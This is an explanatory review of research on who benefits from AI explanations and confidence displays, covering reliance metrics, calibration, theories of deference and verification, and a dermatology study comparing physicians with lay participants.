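# Individual differences in who benefits from AI explanations and uncertainty cues

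## Explanations, confidence displays and what counts as a benefit

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a program examines a photograph or a loan application and proposes an answer, which a doctor, patient or bank clerk then accepts or overrules. Designers often add an *explanation* or a *confidence display* to the answer. An explanation is anything shown with the advice that gives a reason for it. A confidence display is a number, phrase or picture showing how likely the advice is to be right. Designers hope these additions will help people accept good advice more readily and catch bad advice more often.

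Whether that happens may depend on the person. A percentage is little use to someone who cannot work with percentages, and a list of skin features may mean a lot to a dermatologist and nothing to a patient. Most studies report an average over all participants, which can hide one group gaining while another loses. Research on individual differences tries to find out who gains and who loses, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as gaining.

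### One decision, made twice

Suppose a person with no medical training photographs a dark mole with an uneven edge on their forearm. It could be harmless (a nevus) or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The person judges it harmless. The AI system then labels it a melanoma and gives a reason and a confidence figure of 80%. The person looks again and gives a second answer. *Switching* means changing one's first answer to the AI's when the two differ. *Solo accuracy* is how often a person decides correctly without the AI.

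Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran nearly this experiment with 623 members of the public. Each person judged 12 photographs, chosen so that the AI labelled ten correctly and two incorrectly. Participants' accuracy averaged 69.7% without the AI and 75.8% with it.

Asking people for one answer before they see AI advice and another afterward lets researchers see what the advice changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that 20 of them did this. But *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that in real work people often see the advice straight away, and that someone who has already committed to an answer may cling to it.

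An AI system can explain a diagnosis of melanoma in several ways. A heatmap colours the part of the photograph that most influenced the diagnosis, such as the lower edge of the mole. It shows the user where the system found evidence, but not what that evidence was. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) warn in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that a doctor who spots a suspicious feature in the coloured area will assume, perhaps wrongly, that the system used it. Their own system checked the mole for features that dermatologists recognise, labelled it melanoma if it found at least two, then named those features and outlined them on the image.

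Other displays show similar cases, such as photographs of other melanomas that resemble this one. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the system retrieved only images that carried the label it had just predicted, so even a wrong label came with similar images that seemed to support it. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the answer. For example, the label would have been "nevus" if the edge had been even. A written rationale, now usually generated by a language model, argues for the label in sentences. In the same experiment, the rationale for one harmless mole read "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

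The 80% can also appear as a phrase ("probably melanoma") or as a picture, such as ten dots with eight filled in. Ma (2024) counts such figures as explanations in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, but concedes that they do not directly explain anything. It is better to treat explanations and confidence displays separately, because a user can check a reason against the mole, while a percentage gives them nothing to check and is only as reliable as the system's past estimates.

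*Calibration* describes that track record. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the advice is right, so advice marked 80% is right 80% of the time. Say the system labels 50 moles, 20 of them at 90% confidence and 30 at 60%. If 18 of the 20 labels and 18 of the 30 are right, the figures are calibrated. If only 14 of the 20 are right, the true rate behind "90%" is 70%, and a user who takes the figure at face value will give up their own correct answers too easily. Calibration can be checked only over a batch of moles, not on a single one. It also isn't enough by itself. The calibrated system got 36 of its 50 moles right, so a display that put 72% on every mole would be calibrated too, but the user couldn't tell the safer labels from the shakier ones.

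Neural networks' confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, according to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), but the evidence it cites dates from 2017 and does not show how any particular system performs today. Clinicians may also disregard scores that are well calibrated. The melanoma system of Chanda and colleagues displayed calibrated confidence, yet clinicians trusted its low-confidence diagnoses as much as its high-confidence ones.

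### Following right advice and wrong advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four outcomes. The numbers in the table come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with cited sources. The numbers cover the 219 decisions in which only the physician or only the AI was right at the start.

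| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Appropriate reliance (110) | Overreliance (17) |
| Person rejects it | Underreliance (61) | Appropriate reliance (31) |

*Overreliance* is following AI advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and the two need separate rates. The physicians adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and kept their own right answer when the advice was wrong in 31 of 48 (65%).

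Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues devised this pair of rates in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. Other papers may count different things as "overreliance". Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used Schemmer's approach and ten used an older one, which counts any wrong final answer that matches the AI's, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the word to the overall share of advice a person follows, so following 90% of the advice from a system that is right 70% of the time is overreliance.

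The totals matter because no single cell of the table shows a fifth pattern, *deference*, which is accepting more advice of every kind without getting better at telling right from wrong. Deference can look like improvement because it can raise accuracy. Suppose a system gives ten recommendations on yes-or-no questions, seven of them right, and a user can't tell which seven. By the formula of Schoeffer and colleagues, this user will average 50% correct when following half of the advice, 66% when following nine-tenths of it and 70% when following all of it. The 20-point gain comes entirely from accepting more advice. A user who followed the seven right recommendations and rejected the other three would score 100%.

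Lay participants in Xu and colleagues' study behaved much like this. With the AI's label and confidence figure alone, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points on cases where the AI was right and fell by 14.6 where it was wrong. With a written rationale, the rise was 13.4 points and the fall was 21.1. Overall accuracy still improved more with the rationale (7.7 points against 4.8), because the AI was right on ten cases in twelve. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, their accuracy would be lower with the rationale than without it.

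*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet in one of these comparisons, participants correctly overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). Neither comparison gave evidence that the effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice depended on whether the advice was right. An overall gain therefore does not show that anyone got better at spotting errors, and a study has to report results for right and wrong advice separately to show that.

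### Trust, satisfaction and felt understanding

Questionnaire responses are easier to collect than right answers, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review included questionnaires. A typical trust item, from Schemmer and colleagues, is "I think I can trust the AI." Participants may also rate how clear or useful a display was, or how well they understood the advice. These ratings matter because people abandon tools they dislike, but the ratings do not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

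In a 2023 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues tested 116 clinicians in three phases: alone, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus its explanation. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnosis. It was 73.2% with the explanation added, a further increase too small to distinguish from chance. Yet between the second and third phases, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%.

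Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, saw something similar when 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants found a display of probabilities clearer than a heatmap or a written reason, but no display produced significantly more correct answers than the AI's answer alone.

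Explanations can also improve decisions without raising trust. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI. Highlighting these words raised the rate of correct switching from 30% to 39%, a statistically borderline increase, but average trust did not change. Sometimes both results and feelings improve. When Cohen and colleagues moved from visual puzzles to verbal logic questions, a language model's written reasons raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the answer alone, and also received the highest ratings for understanding and clarity.

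Trust is an attitude to the system as a whole, but good decisions depend on what a person does in each case. A person may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time, or trust a system and still notice that it has misjudged a particular mole. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more followed it more, but differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following. The more trusting participants also made less use of the underlying evidence, so a display that raises trust could make errors harder to catch.

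### Measuring the user

*Domain expertise* is skill in the subject of the decision, as distinct from knowledge of AI. Researchers mostly infer it from credentials. Xu and colleagues recruited 153 primary care physicians with between one and 25 years of practice for a second, harder experiment, and the 2026 study of physicians recorded years since residency. Credentials are easy to collect but rather crude, since a doctor may practise for 20 years and seldom examine a mole. A skill test is more direct. Participants classify photographs as nevus or melanoma, with enough images to give a stable score. In a two-step experiment, the first-round answers can also serve as this test.

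*Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially probabilities. Researchers usually measure it with the Berlin Numeracy Test. One item, quoted in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, asks how many of 50 throws of a five-sided die will show an odd number on average (30, because three of the five faces are odd). General samples also need easier questions, such as one in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that asks whether 1 in 100, 1 in 1000 or 1 in 10 is the biggest risk. Other scales ask people to rate their own ability, with items such as "How good are you at working with percentages?" from *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors*. In that paper, the self-rating gave far more consistent scores than a four-item version of the Berlin test (0.87 against 0.59 on an index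 that runs up to 1), but people can be consistently wrong about their own ability.

*Need for cognition* is a personality trait that describes how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. It is not a measure of intelligence. In 1982, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced a questionnaire to measure the trait, in which people rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists need for cognition and expertise among the user characteristics that may contribute to overreliance.

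*AI literacy* is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. It too can be measured with a test or a self-rating, and the two need not agree. For example, a test might include this invented true-or-false item: "A system that is right on 95% of the cases it learned from will be right on 95% of new ones." (It is false.) A self-rating might include the statement, also invented, "I can usually tell when an AI system has made a mistake." Someone can sincerely agree with the second statement and still answer the test item incorrectly.

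Attitude scales measure what people think of AI or machines before a task. One such attitude is *trust propensity*, a general readiness to trust machines before encountering a particular one. A standard item for it is "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to." Schemmer and colleagues collected their trust ratings after the task, which suited their question, but those ratings partly reflect how the AI had just performed, so they cannot be used to measure prior attitudes.

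### When an effect depends on the person

A *moderator* is a trait on which the size or direction of an effect depends. In statistics, an effect that differs between groups is called an *interaction*, and four invented averages are enough to show one.

| Correct decisions | Advice alone | Advice with written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70% | 66% |
| Experts | 76% | 82% |

The written reason lowers novices' performance by 4 points and raises experts' by 6. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 10 points. With equal numbers in each group, the average effect is a gain of 1 point, and anyone who saw only that average would conclude that the reason hardly matters. Experts also outperform novices by 6 points with advice alone, but this is a difference in skill and doesn't show whom the reason helps. Estimating an interaction precisely takes many more participants than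 estimating an average effect.

The table's columns and rows also rest on different kinds of evidence, because researchers can randomly assign people to a display but not to a trait. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned their four displays, so the people who saw heatmaps and those who saw written rationales should have been alike in age, schooling and everything else, apart from chance differences, and a difference in results can be attributed to the display. But people are already experts or novices, numerate or not, when they join a study, and each of these traits is correlated with others.

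If a study finds that percentages help only people who score well on a numeracy test, numeracy may not be the reason. Those people may also be younger, have more education or have tried harder. A participant paid by the task who skims everything will do badly on the numeracy test and also ignore the percentage, so numeracy will appear to moderate the effect when carelessness caused both results. Statistical adjustment only partly solves this problem. Xu and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, race and experience of skin disease, among other things, but researchers can't adjust for what they didn't measure, and effort is hard to measure.

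The problem extends to all of a user's own traits and opinions, including opinions formed during the task. In the 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought that a citation supported the AI's answer adopted correct advice more often than those who saw no support (77% against 34%), and resisted wrong advice less often (35% against 92%). But the physicians judged the support themselves, and those already leaning towards the AI's answer may have judged its sources more favourably, so these differences are not clear evidence that convincing citations cause deference.

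A trait that is only a proxy for something else can still predict who will be harmed, which may be all a hospital needs to decide which staff should see a display. But it is a poor guide to remedies, since teaching people about probability will not help if the underlying problem is carelessness. The causal effect of AI literacy is easier to study because researchers can at least randomly assign people to a course in it.

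## Theory: why the same explanation can help one person and harm another

On a yes-or-no question, a display can change the outcome only when the person and the AI disagree, assuming nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and how often that is the AI depends on how accurate each of them is. So a display can help a novice and harm an expert even if both react to it in the same way.

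### The gain as a formula

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy when working alone. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so the AI is no less accurate on the cases the person gets wrong. The AI is then right and the person wrong in a fraction a(1 − h) of cases, and the person is right and the AI wrong in a fraction h(1 − a).

Now add an explanation to the advice. Say it raises the rate of switching by *r* when the advice is right and by *w* when the advice is wrong. Every extra switch to right advice gains a correct answer and every extra switch to wrong advice loses one, so accuracy changes by

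r·a(1 − h) − w·h(1 − a).

Under pure deference, r and w are the same number, *d*. The terms containing a·h cancel and the change is d(a − h), which is positive for anyone less accurate than the AI and negative for anyone more accurate.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes people 20 percentage points more likely to switch to its answer when they disagree with it, whether or not the AI is right. Over 1,000 cases, someone who is 60% accurate alone will be wrong where the AI is right in 320 cases, and right where it is wrong in 120. The explanation gains them 64 correct answers and loses them 24, so their accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. Someone who is 90% accurate alone will be wrong where the AI is right in only 80 cases, and right where it is wrong in 180. They gain 16 correct answers and lose 36, so their accuracy falls by 2 points.

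| Effect of 20 points more switching | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person right 60% of the time alone | +4 points | +7 points |
| Person right 90% of the time alone | −2 points | +1 point |

With a 95% accurate AI, both people gain, and only someone who is more than 95% accurate alone will lose. The AI's errors also become harder to study, because the person at 90% is right and the AI wrong in only 45 of every 1,000 cases, or about one question in a 20-question experiment.

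With the weaker AI, the more accurate person can still gain, but only if the explanation helps them tell right advice from wrong. Setting the formula to zero shows that r must be more than 2.25 times w. The less accurate person would lose only if the explanation raised switching to wrong advice more than about 2.7 times as much as switching to right advice.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how much people rely on an AI from how accurately they choose when to rely on it. They compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always picks the best occasions to do so. The person's shortfall against this ideal is "discrimination loss", and the ideal's own shortfall from following the AI too often or too seldom is "reliance loss". An explanation that only makes people defer more can reduce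 the reliance loss of someone who follows the AI too seldom, but it doesn't help them judge when to follow it.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Human and model errors are often not independent. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people answered 62.5% of AI-safety questions correctly and a language model answered 65.3% correctly, and their errors had a correlation of 0.41 (0 would mean unrelated, 1 identical). Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have scored 78 to 79%, compared with about 87% if the errors had been independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found positively correlated errors in human and model forecasts, and prompting the model to reason differently from people mostly failed to change this.

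If the person's and the AI's errors are correlated, the two disagree less often. Suppose both are wrong in an extra share *c* of cases, compared with what independent errors would produce. Each kind of disagreement then shrinks by c, and the change in accuracy falls by c(r − w). Under pure deference r equals w, so the change is still d(a − h). Correlation lowers the change only for people who can tell right advice from wrong, because for them r exceeds w.

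Suppose an explanation makes people 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it is right, and 10 points more likely when it is wrong. If the AI is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the person's, someone who is 90% accurate alone gains 0.6 points of accuracy. If the errors have a correlation of 0.41, that person loses 0.4 points, because the AI can correct fewer of their mistakes. Someone who is 60% accurate alone still gains 6.8 points, down from 8.4 with independent errors.

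### Thinking hard enough

Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation would change nothing for a perfectly rational user who already has the case, their own answer and the AI's advice, because the explanation only reworks that information. (This does not hold for a display that adds new evidence, such as a cited source.) On this view, an explanation can help only by making up for human limits. People have different limits, which could explain why r and w differ between them.

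Dual-process theory attributes the limit to effort. It distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, often called System 1 and System 2. Someone who thinks fast may take the presence of a reason as a sign that the advice is good, so r and w rise together. Someone who thinks slowly examines the reason and should switch more often when it holds up. *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control* describes belief bias, a well-known example of fast thinking in which people tend to accept an argument with a believable conclusion even if the logic is bad. A patient who half suspects melanoma may therefore accept a poor argument for it, while one who finds the idea absurd may reject a good one.

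Being able to think slowly is different from being inclined to. *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language* attributes this distinction to the psychologist Keith Stanovich and gives the need for cognition scale as one measure of inclination. The theory predicts that people high in need for cognition will gain more from explanations, provided they can also judge them. But it is loose enough to fit many results after the fact. In some versions, slow thinking starts after a fast answer, and in others both run at once, as *Intuitive thinking predicts false memory formation* explains. There is also no real consensus on what defines the two systems, according to *Development and necessary norms of reasoning*.

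*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) proposes that people think a message through when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Personal relevance and need for cognition affect motivation, while prior knowledge and freedom from distraction affect ability. When either motivation or ability is lacking, people rely more on *peripheral cues*, such as the number of arguments or the reputation of the source. A motivated patient who knows no dermatology may still have to rely on how authoritative the system looks.

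Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the role of motivation. They had 145 undergraduates listen to a recorded report in favour of a compulsory final exam. Half the students believed the exam might start the following year, and half believed it was ten years off. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. The others were influenced more by whether the report came from a national commission under a Princeton professor or from a high-school class. Because the researchers assigned relevance at random, the study is good evidence that relevance changes how people process a message, but it isn't evidence about stable traits.

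Researchers have since used the model to interpret how people respond to AI. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) links careful processing to personal relevance, familiarity and domain knowledge. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) suggests that people think carefully about an intelligent system only when it violates their expectations. If so, most explanations will go unread until the AI contradicts the user, which is when reading them matters.

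However, the model is about persuasion, and a persuasive argument need not be true. In the exam experiment, "strong" arguments were those that had provoked mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test. A language model can write a fluent and convincing reason for a wrong answer, which may persuade a careful reader more than someone who skims it. Petty and Cacioppo also allow for biased thinking, in which a person's initial attitude steers their reasoning. An expert with a firm opinion might use their knowledge to find fault with good advice.

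### The price of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that overreliance can be a reasonable decision that careful thought isn't worth the time. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and picks whichever offers the most benefit for the effort. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Listing a meal's ingredients to justify a calorie estimate would not reduce overreliance, because adding up the ingredients' calories takes about as much work as estimating the total from a photograph of the meal.

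The account predicts less overreliance when explanations are easier to understand and when right answers pay more, and a bigger benefit from explanations on harder tasks. (The same paper tests these predictions with mazes.)

People can differ in whether they find checking an AI's answer worth the effort. Suppose a right answer to a yes-or-no question earns £1 and checking catches every error. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking earns an extra 20p per question on average. Someone who would pay 10p to avoid the effort will check, and someone who would pay 30p won't. If the AI improves to 95%, checking earns only an extra 5p and neither will check. More accurate systems therefore give people less incentive to catch the remaining errors, unless the stakes are high.

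People high in need for cognition should check more because they find mental effort less burdensome. Domain expertise makes checking easier, but it also makes the task easier to do alone, so an explanation may save an expert very little effort. People who find the task hard but the explanation easy should gain the most.

### Knowing enough to check

Some people cannot benefit from an explanation, however much effort they make. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Anyone can verify a line drawn through a maze by checking whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a film review are not enough to verify that the review is positive, because it can praise the special effects at length and still be negative overall.

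Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also outperformed both when they got advice and a confidence score without an explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and the results had already been published.

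Verifying an explanation takes knowledge of the task. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular edge can judge whether it does, while a patient has little to compare the description with. On this account, a written reason should help an expert spot errors but may only make a novice defer to the AI. That contradicts the cost-benefit prediction for novices, unless the task is like the maze, where checking takes no training.

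Even so, the expert may gain less. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with 80% and 50% accuracy on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see exactly when it is right. Avery's accuracy rises to 82% and Blake's to 55%. The gain is a(1 − h), which is the formula above with r = 1 and w = 0. It is larger for Blake because Blake had more mistakes to correct.

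A novice can gain more by deferring to the AI than an expert gains by checking it. Suppose the AI is 80% accurate. A novice who is 60% accurate alone, and whose rate of switching to the AI's answer rises by 30 percentage points whether or not the advice is right, gains 6 points of accuracy. An expert who is 90% accurate alone, and whose switching rises by 30 points only when the advice is right, gains 2.4. Researchers would conclude that the explanation suits novices if they compared overall accuracy, but experts if they compared how well people spotted errors.

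### Different starting beliefs

Confidence displays give people nothing to verify, so their value depends on what the user already believes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows that a person should switch to the AI's answer whenever the AI, at the confidence shown, is more likely to be right than they are. If a calibrated display shows 80%, a person who is 60% sure of their own answer should switch, and one who is 90% sure should not.

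Displaying confidence figures helps people whose own accuracy is neither very low nor very high. The calibrated system described earlier labelled 20 moles at 90% confidence and 30 at 60%, and was right on 72% overall. Someone who can only guess should accept every label, and someone who is right 95% of the time should ignore every label, so neither gains anything from seeing the figures. But someone who is right 75% of the time on both sets of moles can accept the 90% labels and trust their own judgement on the rest, which raises their accuracy to 81%.

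Li and Steyvers assume that people know how accurate they are. A person who is right 60% of the time but feels 95% sure will reject advice they ought to take. Based on an exploratory analysis, Cohen and colleagues suggest that people's initial confidence may affect how willingly they follow advice that contradicts them. Following that advice helps or hurts depending on whether the AI is right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied this problem with 703 people playing a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then saw the AI's probability and could revise their guess. The AI's figures were calibrated in all three main groups, but in one group the researchers chose which cards to show so that, for a given AI figure, players tended to feel surer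 of red when red was less likely. In games where a player's first guess was poor, players in the other two groups ended up making the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in this group. So even calibrated figures help less when the user's own confidence is misleading. The researchers created this mismatch through their choice of cards and did not compare different kinds of people.

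A person's starting beliefs can also rest on some of the same evidence the AI uses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean 83.1%. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw in the same scan, the chance stays at 6.5%. Treating the AI's flag as a separate opinion in that case is called *correlation neglect*. The yes-or-no formula misses this kind of harm because it arises when the doctor and the AI agree.

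Advice is more likely to harm experts than novices when people show correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap. In the model of Amin and colleagues, advice never harms a person who uses it perfectly, though experts gain less than novices. But if a person neglects the overlap and already has three-quarters of the AI's evidence, the model implies that advice makes their estimates worse whenever the AI's information is less than half as precise as their own. The same advice can therefore improve a junior doctor's estimates and worsen a senior doctor's.

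### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | Who should gain most | Who should gain little or lose | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | People less accurate than the AI | People more accurate than the AI | With verification, over novices |
| Dual-process theory | People able and inclined to think slowly | People who go with their first impression | With the elaboration likelihood model, over careful readers of convincing but false reasons |
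| Elaboration likelihood model | Motivated, knowledgeable people, if wrong advice comes with weak reasons | The same people, if wrong advice comes with persuasive reasons | With dual-process theory, as above |
| Cost-benefit | People who find the task hard and the reason easy to check | People for whom checking is as much work as the task | With verification, over novices in specialist tasks |
| Verification | People who know enough to test the reason | People who don't | With deference and cost-benefit, over novices |
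| Belief updating | For confidence displays, people of middling accuracy who know how accurate they are | Near-guessers, people far better than the AI, and people who misjudge themselves | With deference, over the least accurate people |

Theory alone cannot settle these conflicts because it predicts the direction of each effect but not its size. Expertise should make people better at checking the AI's advice, but experts also make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct and may use more of the same evidence as the AI. Whether an expert benefits overall depends on the values of r, w and c, which only experiments can measure. Some results won't distinguish between the accounts. If people high in need for cognition reject more wrong advice, the reason may be that they think more deeply, find checking less tiring or know more. Separating these reasons would require an experiment that varies the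 effort of checking and the knowledge it requires independently, with enough people high and low in need for cognition to compare.

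## Experiments comparing experts with novices

Researchers can test whether expertise changes the effect of an explanation by giving experts and novices the same kinds of AI help. The skin-disease study by Xu and colleagues did this with 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, and the December 2025 preprint has the detailed results. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The study has good evidence that a written explanation can mislead a beginner, but much less evidence that one can help an expert.

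### Two groups with two tasks

Members of the public judged whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma. Physicians saw photographs of many skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, most likely first. Ten of each physician's 12 photographs showed atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a rash) or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer). The other two came from a pool of 30 further conditions. The AI's diagnosis was right in about 79% of the physicians' cases and 83% of the public's. In both experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see either only the AI's label and confidence figure, or those plus a heatmap, similar images or a written rationale.

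The public gained largely by deferring to the AI, and deferred most to the written rationale. Compared with the label alone, the rationale increased their gain from right advice by 5.1 points and their loss from wrong advice by 6.2 points. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance on its own, but their sum, 11.3 points, has a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 22 points. The rationale therefore probably increased deference, but by an uncertain amount.

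Three dermatologists also rated how accurate and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, a written rationale raised the public's accuracy by about 12 points more than a heatmap did, and by 9 points more than a set of similar images. Most people evidently couldn't tell that the rationale was weak, which helped them in these cases because the AI was right.

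The physicians' results looked quite different.

| Physicians | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis among three |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Gain with label and confidence only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Gain with heatmap | +21.6 points | +48.8 points |
| Gain with similar images | +21.0 points | +43.8 points |
| Gain with written rationale | +17.7 points | +36.9 points |

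According to Zewe, clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This is true for their first diagnosis, but when any of their three diagnoses counted, they did slightly better with the heatmap. They did worst with the written rationale on both measures. They scored 8 points lower with it than with the prediction alone, but this difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 21 points worse to 4 points better. Each combination of the four displays and two presentation orders had only about 19 physicians.

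Written rationales seemed to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with a rationale, compared with 0.08 without AI. Among the public, rationales weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Physicians had few right answers to lose

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points with any display, which is indistinguishable from no change. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, calls this resilience a "firewall".

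Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when the person would otherwise have been right. Physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first in just 11.5% of cases, while members of the public working alone were right in 69.7%. The AI was wrong in about 2.5 of the cases each physician saw and in two of the cases each member of the public saw. If both groups were as accurate alone on those cases as on the rest, bad advice could have spoiled an average of 0.3 right answers per physician and 1.4 per member of the public. Always following the AI would then have lowered accuracy on those cases by about 12 percentage points for physicians and about 70 for the public.

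The task format may also have protected the physicians. They had three blank lines to fill in, so they could add the AI's answer without abandoning their own, which isn't possible when someone has to choose between "harmless" and "melanoma" and the AI disagrees with them.

Physicians' caution also made them reject much of the good advice they needed. If they had copied the AI's diagnosis every time, they would have ranked the right one first in about 79% of cases. With the AI's help, they did so in about 33%, or 60% counting any of the three diagnoses they listed. Members of the public came much closer to the score they would have gotten by copying, reaching 75.8% with an AI that was right 83.3% of the time.

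### Medical students on the physicians' task

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This comparison is better evidence about expertise than the one between physicians and the public, because the students and physicians judged the same kinds of cases with the same AI.

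The researchers also classed participants as "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 13 points. It was 7.3 points lower among those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease.

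This definition confuses deference with lack of skill. If the AI is wrong on two cases, a physician who ignores it completely and is right 11.5% of the time still has a 78% chance of getting both wrong and being counted as deferential. If students know less about skin disease than physicians, more of them will count as deferential even if they rely on the AI no more than physicians do.

The same problem affects another widely reported finding, that the weakest performers deferred most. Deferential members of the public were right 65.8% of the time before they saw any advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Some of that gap comes from the definition of deferential, which selects people who got two particular photographs wrong after seeing advice. These people had often got the same photographs wrong before seeing it.

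Weaker performers may still defer more, but that would not mean that deference harmed them. Deferential members of the public gained 9.3 points from the AI and the others gained 3.8, as the gain formula predicts when an AI is more accurate than the people it advises. Deferential physicians also gained more than other physicians (23.5 points versus 11.7). The students' greater willingness to follow the AI was probably an advantage on a task where it was right about seven times as often as an unaided physician.

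Columbia DBMI also reports that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Among physicians who received written rationales, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI went first. But the detailed analysis found no statistically significant difference between the two orders for physicians, and their final accuracy was about the same either way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for asking doctors to answer first, though doing so may well be sensible.

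### What recruited groups can show

The public and the physicians differed in more than medical training. They did different tasks with advice from different AI models, and the researchers told the language model to write its rationales for "a lay person" in one experiment and for "a general medical expert" in the other. The public came from Facebook groups and Prolific, a website for paid study participants, while the physicians came from hospital networks and professional platforms, so the two groups may also have had different reasons for taking part.

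Expertise and task were *confounded*. They changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference between the groups. Physicians might have deferred to a fluent argument about a mole just as the public did. Members of the public might have looked resilient on the physicians' task because they would have had almost no correct answers to abandon.

Comparisons within each group do not have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to displays. The written rationale seems to have made this sample of the public more deferential than the label alone did. Comparing the groups can also show what happens when a company gives patients one tool and doctors another, but it cannot show what would happen if a patient learned more dermatology.

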